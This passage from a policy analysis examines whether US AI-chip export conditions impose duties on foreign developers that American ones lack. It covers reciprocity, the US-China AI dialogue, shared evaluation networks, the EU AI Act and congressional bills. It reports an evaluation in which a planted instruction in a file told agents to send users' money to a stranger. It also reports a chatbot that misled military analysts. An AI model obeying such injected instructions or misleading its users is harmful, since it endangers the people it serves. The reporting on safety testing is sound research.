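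Amodei runs a company that would have to obey this law, which makes his support more convincing than a foreign rival's would be. His position also gives him an interest in rules that Anthropic could meet more easily than its competitors. The sequence has a more practical weakness, which he half admits. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares American politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The plan's second step is an act of Congress, so it cannot reach any ally until Congress acts.

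### Home first or both at once

Acting at home first is the clearest answer to the charge, since Washington would demand only duties that American developers already had. This order also worked in the shrimp case. A domestic law would be a costly signal of the kind Fearon described and would show recipients that companies can carry out the tests and still make money.

However, if the United States waits ten years for Congress to act, recipients' models go without mandatory tests for that time, and American consistency does nothing to protect the people those models put at risk. A government that binds itself first also gives up some bargaining leverage. Other countries may benefit from the safer American models without making commitments of their own.

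The worry about going first is greatest when the obligation slows development. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that when Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he said that if the United States and China were level, each would have every reason to keep pushing forward, and he worried about what that would mean for American efforts to restrict the risks by law.

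If both sides accept a limit together, neither has to trust the other to follow later. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose such an agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and some dangerous research while leaving current AI applications available. Because the two governments do not trust each other, the plan depends heavily on verification, which may be as hard to achieve as getting one country to go first.

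Whether the United States should bind itself first or at the same time as other countries depends on the duty. Testing and reporting do little to reduce a developer's lead, so the United States has no good reason to wait for others before requiring them at home. A ceiling on training could hold American companies back while Chinese ones carried on, so it makes sense for the main competitors to accept it together. A ceiling that only the United States and the Gulf states accepted would be fair between them but would leave out China, the country whose absence worries Washington. Imposing the ceiling on the Gulf states alone in the meantime would revive the charge that the United States demands limits it does not accept itself.

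### The dialogue with China

The United States and China took a small step toward acting together in September 2026, when they agreed during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November", while the Chinese government said "in November".

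The agreement is reciprocal in form, but neither side accepted a duty to test, report or limit anything. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. According to a commentary in Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), China insists on reciprocity here because it does not want the United States alone to define the threshold.

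The same commentary recounts an incident, reported by CNN, that shows why a two-way channel could be uncomfortable for Washington. According to CNN, an AI chatbot had led American military analysts to believe that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. A channel limited to runaway Chinese models would not cover such an incident, while a broader one would require the United States to admit to China a military error that had nearly led it to board a Chinese ship.

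Chinese sources expected the November round to be more concrete. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists a common definition of major risks and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what should happen to a side that fails to do so. Consequences for failing to report would make reporting something like a binding duty. The article also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that his state could build trust and a framework with China while the federal government moved more slowly. Of the two governments, only California already has reporting duties in force.

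The dialogue has already met if the talks held in the days before the summit count as a meeting. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides discussed AI in those talks, which China's Commerce Ministry called their first dialogue on the subject. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would share testing methods in Shenzhen.

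The leaders met on November 19, and Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also cover chips and trade, but not testing methods. A caption in Caixin's November 24 commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still gave November as the date of the next round. The public record to early December shows talks in September and a leaders' meeting that touched on AI, but no separate session of the dialogue since the summit.

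The dialogue also keeps safety and chips apart. Huxiu reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, had ruled chip controls out of the September talks, and the Commerce Department tightened them in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Trump used that meeting to oppose global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). So the talks do not yet answer the charge. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the talks to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance. The Caixin commentary suggests that the talks should next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Either proposal would give the two governments a common duty to accept, which they now lack.

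### One clause, tested

Suppose Washington and Abu Dhabi wanted a reciprocal version of the testing condition. In plain words, it might run:

> Before a developer in either country releases a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, an independent evaluator must test whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon. Each government shall make this duty law, penalize breaches, and send the other a summary of each result within 30 days. The duty begins in both countries on the same day. If one government repeals the duty or stops enforcing it, the other may suspend its own after a year's notice, and neither may restrict chip exports in response.

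These duties are identical, so the clause would defeat premise 2 for this test. No current American law requires an independent test of this kind, so Congress would have to act. Because the duty begins everywhere on the same day, Abu Dhabi would owe nothing until Congress acted, a protection that West Germany and Japan lacked.

A full account of how a model helped with a pathogen would itself be useful to a terrorist, so the governments would exchange summaries. The evaluator would see the company's secrets, but the other government would not. The national security exemption that American negotiators would surely request is a harder problem. Johnson's exclusion worked fairly well because a civilian power station and a weapons plant are separate buildings. With AI, the armed forces may use the same commercial model as everyone else, so an exemption for any model with a military use could cover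 most frontier models. The clause avoids some of this problem because it applies only when a model is released, and a model built solely for the military would never be released. But the clause also doesn't cover models that companies use only in-house.

**Verification.** Releases are public, so Abu Dhabi could compare the list of new American models with the summaries it received and ask about any that were missing. It would be harder to tell whether a company that claimed to have used 9 × 10²⁵ operations had used twice as many. Belfield describes one remedy, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns this without seeing what the chip is computing. Washington would have to allow such checks in Texas as well as in Abu Dhabi. The Savannah River inspections suggest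 that a few visits a year would make the arrangement formally reciprocal, but the visits would reassure recipients only if the other side chose the sites from a complete list.

A lenient evaluator would be harder to spot than a missing test. Anthropic's proposal includes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, so that companies cannot choose the most lenient one. The clause would need a similar system, with both governments taking part in the ratings.

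**Repeal.** Congress could later undo the American half even if the Senate had approved the clause as a treaty, because a later statute overrides an earlier treaty under American law. An administration could also just stop enforcing it, as the Trump administration did with the diffusion framework, so the clause treats non-enforcement like repeal. Suspension is an unattractive remedy because it would leave both countries with fewer tests. The year's notice gives Congress time to reconsider, and a government that thinks the tests are worthwhile can keep them for its own benefit.

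The promise about chips is the weakest part. A president who had abandoned the testing duty might well break that promise too, and Abu Dhabi has no comparable supply to withhold in return. It could protect itself by asking to receive, on the day the duty begins, several years of export licenses and as many of the chips as it can install. It would then have working hardware for three to five years after an American repeal, even if the next administration broke the promise.

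## Shared evaluation bodies as an answer

If American officials design tests and run them on foreign models, a developer whose model fails can suspect them of rigging the result, however good the tests are. A shared evaluator that neither side controls would give American and foreign models the same tests and score them the same way.

Shared evaluation bodies would address much of the complaint about testing, because American developers would no longer set their own pass marks and recipients would not have to meet Washington's. Foreign publics might also distrust the results less. Chaudoin and Lim's experiment suggests that they react less badly to an accusation from an international court than to one from Washington, though it gives little reason to think an international body would persuade many people.

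But a shared test does not by itself impose the same duties on every developer. Suppose G42 and OpenAI each submit a model, and both fail the same test for help with biological weapons. If G42 then loses its chips while OpenAI publishes an explanation and releases its model anyway, the double standard remains even though the evaluator has settled the facts. Premise 2, the claim about missing duties at home, is false only if American developers must take the test and face comparable consequences for a bad result.

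### Three designs

Under mutual recognition, each country's institute tests its own developers and other governments accept the results. Aviation has used this method since the Chicago Convention of 1944, which obliges members to accept one another's airworthiness certificates if the issuing country's rules meet international minimum standards. Mutual recognition is cheap, and companies do not have to reveal their secrets to foreigners. But it works only while other governments trust the home regulator. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China and many other countries grounded the plane before the United States did. European regulators then carried out their own review and cleared the plane two months after the United States did.

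In joint testing, institutes from several countries agree on tasks and scoring, test the same models and compare results. Each can see how the others work, so they rely less on trust. But developers of closed models must grant access, and the arrangement lapses when the exercise ends.

A standing international agency would have its own staff, budget and legal right to test. Belfield proposes building an International AI Agency from the existing network of national institutes. It would start with evaluations and later try out data center inspections. A treaty could protect such an agency from any one member, but would take years to negotiate.

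No agency of this kind exists for AI. China is setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which 38 countries had joined as founding members by November 2026, according to IT之家's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入* (2026). If the organization ever tested models, Washington would probably doubt its neutrality for the same reasons others doubt Washington's.

### The network of national institutes

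The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing to a shared evaluator. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The American testing center had dropped "safety" from its name earlier in 2025, though the changes may be unrelated.

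UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Several of them are large buyers of American chips, so the network includes recipients in the broad sense. Singapore is also one of the five countries whose access Washington restricted in November 2026. The other four (Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil) are not members, and neither are the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia joined the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence in February 2026, but the partnership is a policy forum hosted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

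A Gulf developer could therefore object to the network's tests much as it would to Washington's, because nobody from its country helped to write them. Supporting that country's membership would be a small concession for the United States, and a sensible one to make before attaching any testing condition to chips.

The network has published three joint exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the documents to identify each member's role and found no later exercise.

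| Exercise | Models | Tasks | American role |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B, from the American company Meta | Public benchmarks of arithmetic, reading and general knowledge, the last in 14 languages | One of three leaders |
| February 2025 | For the language tests, Mistral Large (French) and Gemma 2 27B (American) | More than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, plus cybersecurity tests | Comments on the cybersecurity analysis |
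| July 2025 | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two unnamed open-source models for hacking | 156 tasks in each of nine languages, plus 119 hacking puzzles | None |

The first exercise was mainly about method. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains that the American, British and Singaporean teams recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers, so members could see how those choices affected the scores. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

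The second exercise came closest to answering the charge, because it tested a French model and an American one with the same safety prompts. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). An AI model scored the answers, and people checked the scores. They disagreed with more than 5 percent of the scores in six of the ten languages tested, and with almost 19 percent in Japanese.

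*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which tested agents, AI models that can use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others looked innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so no real money moved. Singapore ran the main tests, and people who knew each language graded the agents' actions.

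The larger model passed between 33 and 57 percent of its tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14 and 35 percent. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not work the tools, so not every failure involved harm. Two other AI models acted as judges. One disagreed with the human markers in 15 to 36 percent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 percent, and both were usually too lenient. In one task, an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classed the request as harmless.

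These results are too rough to support a decision about anyone's chips. If the 156 tasks were a random sample, a pass rate of 46 percent would have a margin of error of about eight points either way (1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 156)), and each model was tested only once in each language. Seah and colleagues say they were studying how to test agents, not ranking models.

The hacking tests are more encouraging for mutual recognition. The United Kingdom, Australia and the EU's AI Office each varied the setup, for example by rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools. Most of these changes had little effect on success, and the choice of benchmark mattered far more. If that holds generally, two competent institutes running the same test should get similar results, and governments will argue about which test to run.

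None of the three exercises was designed to measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the models they named were already public. A safety condition would usually require tests before release, when only the developer has the model. The first common guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers only tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something difficult. It also leaves out how to interpret results, so the members have not agreed on what score would make a model too dangerous to release.

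### The American testing center

Washington could run the tests itself through the Commerce Department's testing center. The center began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its current name and calls it industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. The new name fits a September 2026 executive order that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

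The change in whom the staff report to matters more. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of November 8, cites two anonymous former government officials as saying that officials at the center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a similar account from The Information, in which three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months before, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the center.

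The center was already weak. It dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now filling in. It has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's funding.

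None of this shows that anyone has altered a test result. Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Government testers elsewhere also answer to ministers; the UK's institute, for example, is part of a government department. Answering to politicians would be less of a problem if the center published its methods and findings, because outsiders could then spot a suspicious result.

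For foreign models, though, the conflict of interest is serious. The White House promotes American AI companies and also negotiates chip deals with the governments whose developers the center would be testing. If it could influence the verdict on G42's model, it could offer a pass as a reward or threaten a failure. The center's 2025 mandate adds to the suspicion. It directed the center to resist foreign regulation of American technology and, as ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports, to "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". The center may still test foreign models fairly, but their developers have no way of knowing.

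The center could still contribute its skills to a shared evaluator. The 2025 hacking tests used software the center had written, even though the United States took no part in them. But its judgment alone is not currently enough to justify cutting off a foreign company's chip supply.

### How the United States rates foreign aviation regulators

Aviation shows how a powerful country can judge others without acting as the only judge. In January 1990, a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. Two years later, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to assess whether foreign governments properly supervised the airlines that flew to the United States. The FAA says it rates governments rather than individual airlines, against the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel.

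A government that does not meet the standard goes into Category 2. Its airlines may usually keep their existing flights to the United States but may not add new ones, and American airlines may not sell seats on those flights under their own flight codes. Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023.

ICAO audits its members against the same standards, including the United States, which it audited in November 2007. Its auditors examine eight elements of a country's safety system, such as laws, inspector training and the handling of known problems, and the FAA examines the same eight abroad. Mexican officials whose agency lost its Category 1 rating could complain that the FAA had misjudged the agency, but not that the United States had invented a standard for Mexico alone.

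The arrangement is unequal. The FAA alone decides the category, and a poor ICAO audit would not automatically ground an American airline. Members may also depart from an ICAO standard if they notify the organization, and the United States has done so many times. This is tolerable because American airlines are under binding safety rules at home, and the FAA can fine them or ground their planes. The audit gives foreigners evidence that those rules are good enough, but it could not have replaced them.

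A version for AI would start with a standard for testers. The network could agree on what a competent national institute needs, such as independence from developers, qualified staff and published results. Teams from several countries would then check each institute, including the American one, and Washington could offer easier terms on chip exports to countries whose institutes passed. But the American center might well fail, because it has no permanent director and no longer publishes its reports.

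### What happened when peers graded the United States

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, has gone further than ICAO in embarrassing its strongest member. Officials from member governments visit a country, read its laws and grade it. One of the task force's standards concerns shell companies. If no record shows who owns a company, the police may never connect a drug trafficker to the house he bought through it.

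The task force rated the United States non-compliant on this point in 2006. Its December 2016 evaluation gave the same grade for the law and the lowest of four grades for results. Congress eventually responded with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on January 1, 2021 as part of a defense bill passed over President Trump's veto. The act required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them. It lists compliance with international standards on money laundering among its aims, so the bad grades probably helped, although American police and prosecutors had wanted the law for their own reasons.

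Reporting began in January 2024. That March, the task force raised the American grade to "largely compliant", the second best of four.

A year later, the Treasury undid most of it. Its interim rule of March 2025 exempted every company formed in the United States and kept the reporting duty only for foreign companies registered to do business there. Even those companies no longer had to name their American owners. Court cases had already held up the deadline for companies formed before 2024, so most American companies never had to report. The Treasury could make these changes without a vote in Congress because the act allowed it to exempt whole classes of companies.

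Congress adopted the duty partly because foreigners had criticized a gap in American law, but it ended up applying only to foreigners. Few real cases fit the charge more closely. The case also suggests that if Congress ever passes a testing law to match conditions on chips, it should not let an agency exempt domestic developers as a class.

Still, the episode supports peer review more than its ending suggests. Officials from smaller countries gave the United States a failing grade twice, and the United States stayed in the organization and changed its law. But those officials had no way to make the change last. The task force can place a country with many serious weaknesses on a public list for closer monitoring, which makes foreign banks wary of doing business there. The UAE was on that list from March 2022 to February 2024. One bad grade is not enough to put a country on the list, so the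 United States did not avoid it through favoritism, but American officials have not faced the pressure that the listing put on Emirati officials.

### Secrets, skills and control

Air safety rules are public, but a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen has to stay partly secret. Published questions could help a terrorist, and developers could train their models to pass. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian institute favors explaining an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding sensitive material, such as questions about biological weapons. That is enough for readers who trust the tester, but a developer that had failed a secret American test would want more information.

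Governments could reduce the problem by letting a third country's institute, perhaps Singapore's, keep the test questions, run them on American and foreign models alike, and publish only the scores. Washington would not want to share anything based on classified intelligence, so the common test might be weaker than the best American one. The weaker test is worth accepting if the result decides who gets chips, and the United States could still use its secret tests to advise its own developers.

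Unequal expertise is harder to fix. In the 2025 agent tests, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks about fraud and phishing, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran any models. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Canada, a rich country, has no recorded model runs in any of the exercises either, so money does not fully explain who ran models. Kenya and Canada may have preferred a smaller role, and the published reports may also omit some work.

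The division of labor affects the results as well as fairness. The AI judges disagreed most with people on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India has no institute in the network, and Kenya's institute had no control over the scoring. Since the AI judges were usually too lenient, a dangerous model could look safer in those languages than it was. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the testing. That would give a recipient some control over how the tests work, in addition to membership in the network.

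The United States has so far gone from leading the joint tests to commenting on them to not taking part, though it has the power to capture a shared evaluation body. It has the most developers and could delay chip licenses to punish a member that annoyed it. An evaluator that Washington ignores cannot help it answer the charge, because American models would be tested only if they were public or their developers volunteered them.

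Companies could also capture a shared evaluation body, since testers depend on them for access to unreleased models. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, criticizes a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, under which the American center would develop its test methods with the companies it tested. Khan accepts that the government lacks some of the skills and access needed, but thinks it could acquire them and do the work alone. The external auditors promised in the September 2026 accord would not solve the problem of capture, because each company hires its own. An international body would need a legal right of access and a budget that no single company or country could cut.

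### A failed test without a consequence

Evaluation alone restricts nothing, even when done perfectly. OpenAI's proposal would make testing before release compulsory, but Khan points out that the center could not stop a release and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. With a budget of $10 million a year, the center might miss many deadlines. Nuclear inspectors also only report what they find and leave governments to act.

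In aviation, a Category 2 rating keeps a country's airlines from adding flights. A chip condition could just as easily attach a consequence to a failed evaluation abroad, since Washington could refuse the developer's next license. A developer in the United States would face no consequence unless Congress or the states wrote one into law. A fair design would attach equivalent consequences to the same result, so that a developer in either Abu Dhabi or San Francisco could not sell a model that failed until it had fixed the problem and passed a second test.

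Without that step, a shared evaluator could make Washington's position worse. Governments that receive American demands now have to argue about which American rules count as comparable. With a shared evaluator, they could compare an American developer's score with a foreign developer's on the same test, and see what happened to each developer afterwards.

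## Duties on developers wherever they are based

Governments could prevent that outcome by attaching one rule, with one set of consequences, to the training of a frontier model. This developer-level duty would apply to whoever trains the model, whatever the company's nationality and wherever its data center is. In medicine, for example, Swiss and American companies must both win approval from the Food and Drug Administration before selling a new drug in the United States, and the agency inspects factories in both countries. A Swiss company may find the trials excessive, but it cannot complain that its American competitors avoid them.

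A rule like this would treat G42 as a developer rather than as a buyer of chips. Like identical reciprocal duties, it would defeat premise 2, but Washington could adopt it without Abu Dhabi's agreement. Washington would then need another way to enforce it against a company in Abu Dhabi.

### How a national rule crosses borders

Countries most commonly impose duties on foreign developers through market access, by requiring a company to follow their rules if it wants to sell to their residents. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for cases in which companies follow European rules worldwide because separate product lines would cost more. Frontier models seem well suited to this, since a developer that has paid for one enormous training run will not want to repeat it for a second market. But a developer can also stay out of a market, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept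 some new models out of Europe and blamed unpredictable regulation. Market access also gives a country no leverage over a foreign state laboratory that serves only its own government.

Export controls on chips can reach some developers that market access rules miss. The Bureau of Industry and Security could make compliance with the general rule a condition of every chip export license. Even a company with no American customers would then have to comply to replace its chips. The condition would take longer to affect a developer that has just filled a data center, and it would not affect one that uses Chinese chips.

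A third route is for cloud companies to put the same testing clause in their contracts with every customer that trains a frontier model. They would be reluctant to enforce it against their largest customers, so it would probably need the backing of a law. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a narrower rule that would have required American cloud companies to report certain large training runs by foreign customers. It complemented the domestic reporting duty in Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked. If Biden had finished the cloud rule before he left office, the reporting duty on foreign customers' training runs would have outlasted the domestic one.

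### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the main working example of a duty imposed directly on developers. It covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Most providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative in it.

Providers generally have to document how they built the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It must then do four things:

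- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and tampering.

These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Act gave the Commission the power to enforce them from August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could therefore be fined up to $600 million, while California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the provider if it refuses.

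A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can show that it complies. Its safety chapter concentrates on the risks of loss of control, harmful manipulation, and help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must find its own way to prove that it does.

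American developers therefore already have a binding duty to evaluate their most capable models if they sell them in Europe, as does a Gulf developer with European customers. This narrows the practical gap between G42 and OpenAI, but it does little to strengthen Washington's position, because premise 2 concerns the rules the United States itself imposes.

An American rule copied from the Act would also be incomplete. The Act sets no ceiling on training and lets developers run many of their own evaluations. It mostly leaves out models that a company uses only internally, and it excludes military and national security uses altogether.

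### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had several frontier AI bills and drafts before it and had passed none. The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the main proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers by size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, as the LessWrong essay *Congress moves at tech pace* explains. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. According to the Office of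 Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), it would have to register with the Commerce Department as well.

The highest tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Private organizations licensed by the department would assess whether these developers adequately control catastrophic risk. The bill defines adequate control as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, but it does not specify whose benefits count. If an Emirati model mostly benefited people in the Gulf, an American regulator would have to decide how much weight to give those benefits.

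The bill is stricter than California's law on theft, because a developer would have to report stolen model weights even if nobody was hurt. The government could also suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, puts the civil penalty for defying an emergency order at up to $10 million per violation per day. Willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

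Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. The new version keeps the independent evaluators and the power to block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues report that it contains no binding federal safety standards. Developers would have to submit to scrutiny but would not have to meet a safety level set by the government.

The SAFE AI Act would set such a level. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company used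 it internally or released it. The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, could also require developers to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop a model. Computing power is an obvious input to limit.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act a day after the SAFE AI draft appeared, according to Targeted News Service's *Sen. Schiff Introduces Major AI Safety Package* (2026). His bill would create a licensing system in which independent organizations evaluate advanced models and no developer may release one without approval.

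A separate group of senators, led by Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, was negotiating a bill in September. It would give developers a "duty of care", an obligation to take reasonable precautions against catastrophe. The commerce secretary could demand proof of those precautions and send government auditors to test products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026). When *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the talks, the negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have.

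Anthropic has circulated a draft AI safety bill of its own, which Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine companies and their models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

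Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. That seems right if export law does allow orders like the one of June 2026, which came with no published finding of such a risk. Developers would at least know in advance what could get a model blocked under the draft.

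| Proposal | Who tests | Power to block a release | Limits on training | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organizations | Yes | In the July text, only by emergency order | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Yes | Yes, if CAISI sets them | Stronger laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Yes, and every release needs approval | None reported | Stronger laws survive |
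| Senate negotiators' draft | Government auditors, if the secretary sends them | Yes, and the company can challenge it in court | None reported | Overrides some |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Only for an imminent catastrophe | None reported | Overrides some |

Members of Congress have also proposed narrower measures. A 2025 Senate bill would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and would fine developers at least $1 million a day for noncompliance, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a guaranteed way to shut AI systems down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, calls the use of export law against Anthropic's models awkward. Another bill would direct CAISI to monitor how far AI systems can develop their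 own successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. It would give the government better information but would not restrict any developer.

### Start dates and foreign developers

The SAFE AI draft would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its duties would start after 18 months. If it became law in March 2027, American developers would have until September 2028 to comply. A chip condition that took effect on signature would bind a Gulf company for a year and a half before its American competitors had the same duty. Washington could avoid this by starting the chip condition and the domestic duties on the same day. The July FRONTIER text is somewhat faster, with regulations due in 180 days and the first frameworks and audits within a year.

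That text has no nationality test and covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" whose model is available or used in such commerce. A Gulf company that sold a frontier model to Americans would clearly be covered. Coverage would be much less certain if the company trained the model in Abu Dhabi and sold it only to Emiratis. American courts presume that a statute does not apply abroad unless Congress clearly says so, and in 2010 the Supreme Court repeated that a general reference to foreign commerce is not enough. If Congress wants the rule to cover every buyer of American chips, it should therefore say so explicitly.

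Neither Hashim and colleagues nor Rozen, who reported on the Senate talks, says whether the SAFE AI or MONITOR Acts would cover foreign developers. This matters less for premise 2 than it might seem, because even a law that bound only American companies would give Washington a domestic rule to cite when it made the same demand abroad. But that law would not be a common rule, and Washington would need a separate chip condition to reach foreign developers.

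### Which bill would remove premise 2

The FRONTIER Act would be enough for reporting. Like the SAFE AI Act, it would turn duties that now exist only in state law into federal ones, so critics could no longer say that the government setting export terms requires nothing of its own developers.

Whether a domestic testing rule would match US demands abroad depends on what Washington asks for. If it wanted a government test with a government pass mark, only the SAFE AI Act would clearly impose the same duty at home. The MONITOR Act would match a requirement that recipients pass an independent evaluation and obtain approval before release. The revised FRONTIER Act would match a demand for independent assessment, but not for a particular result. Anthropic's draft also comes close to matching a demand for independent assessment, but its high bar for blocking a model would make it a poor match for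 a requirement that a Gulf company pass every test.

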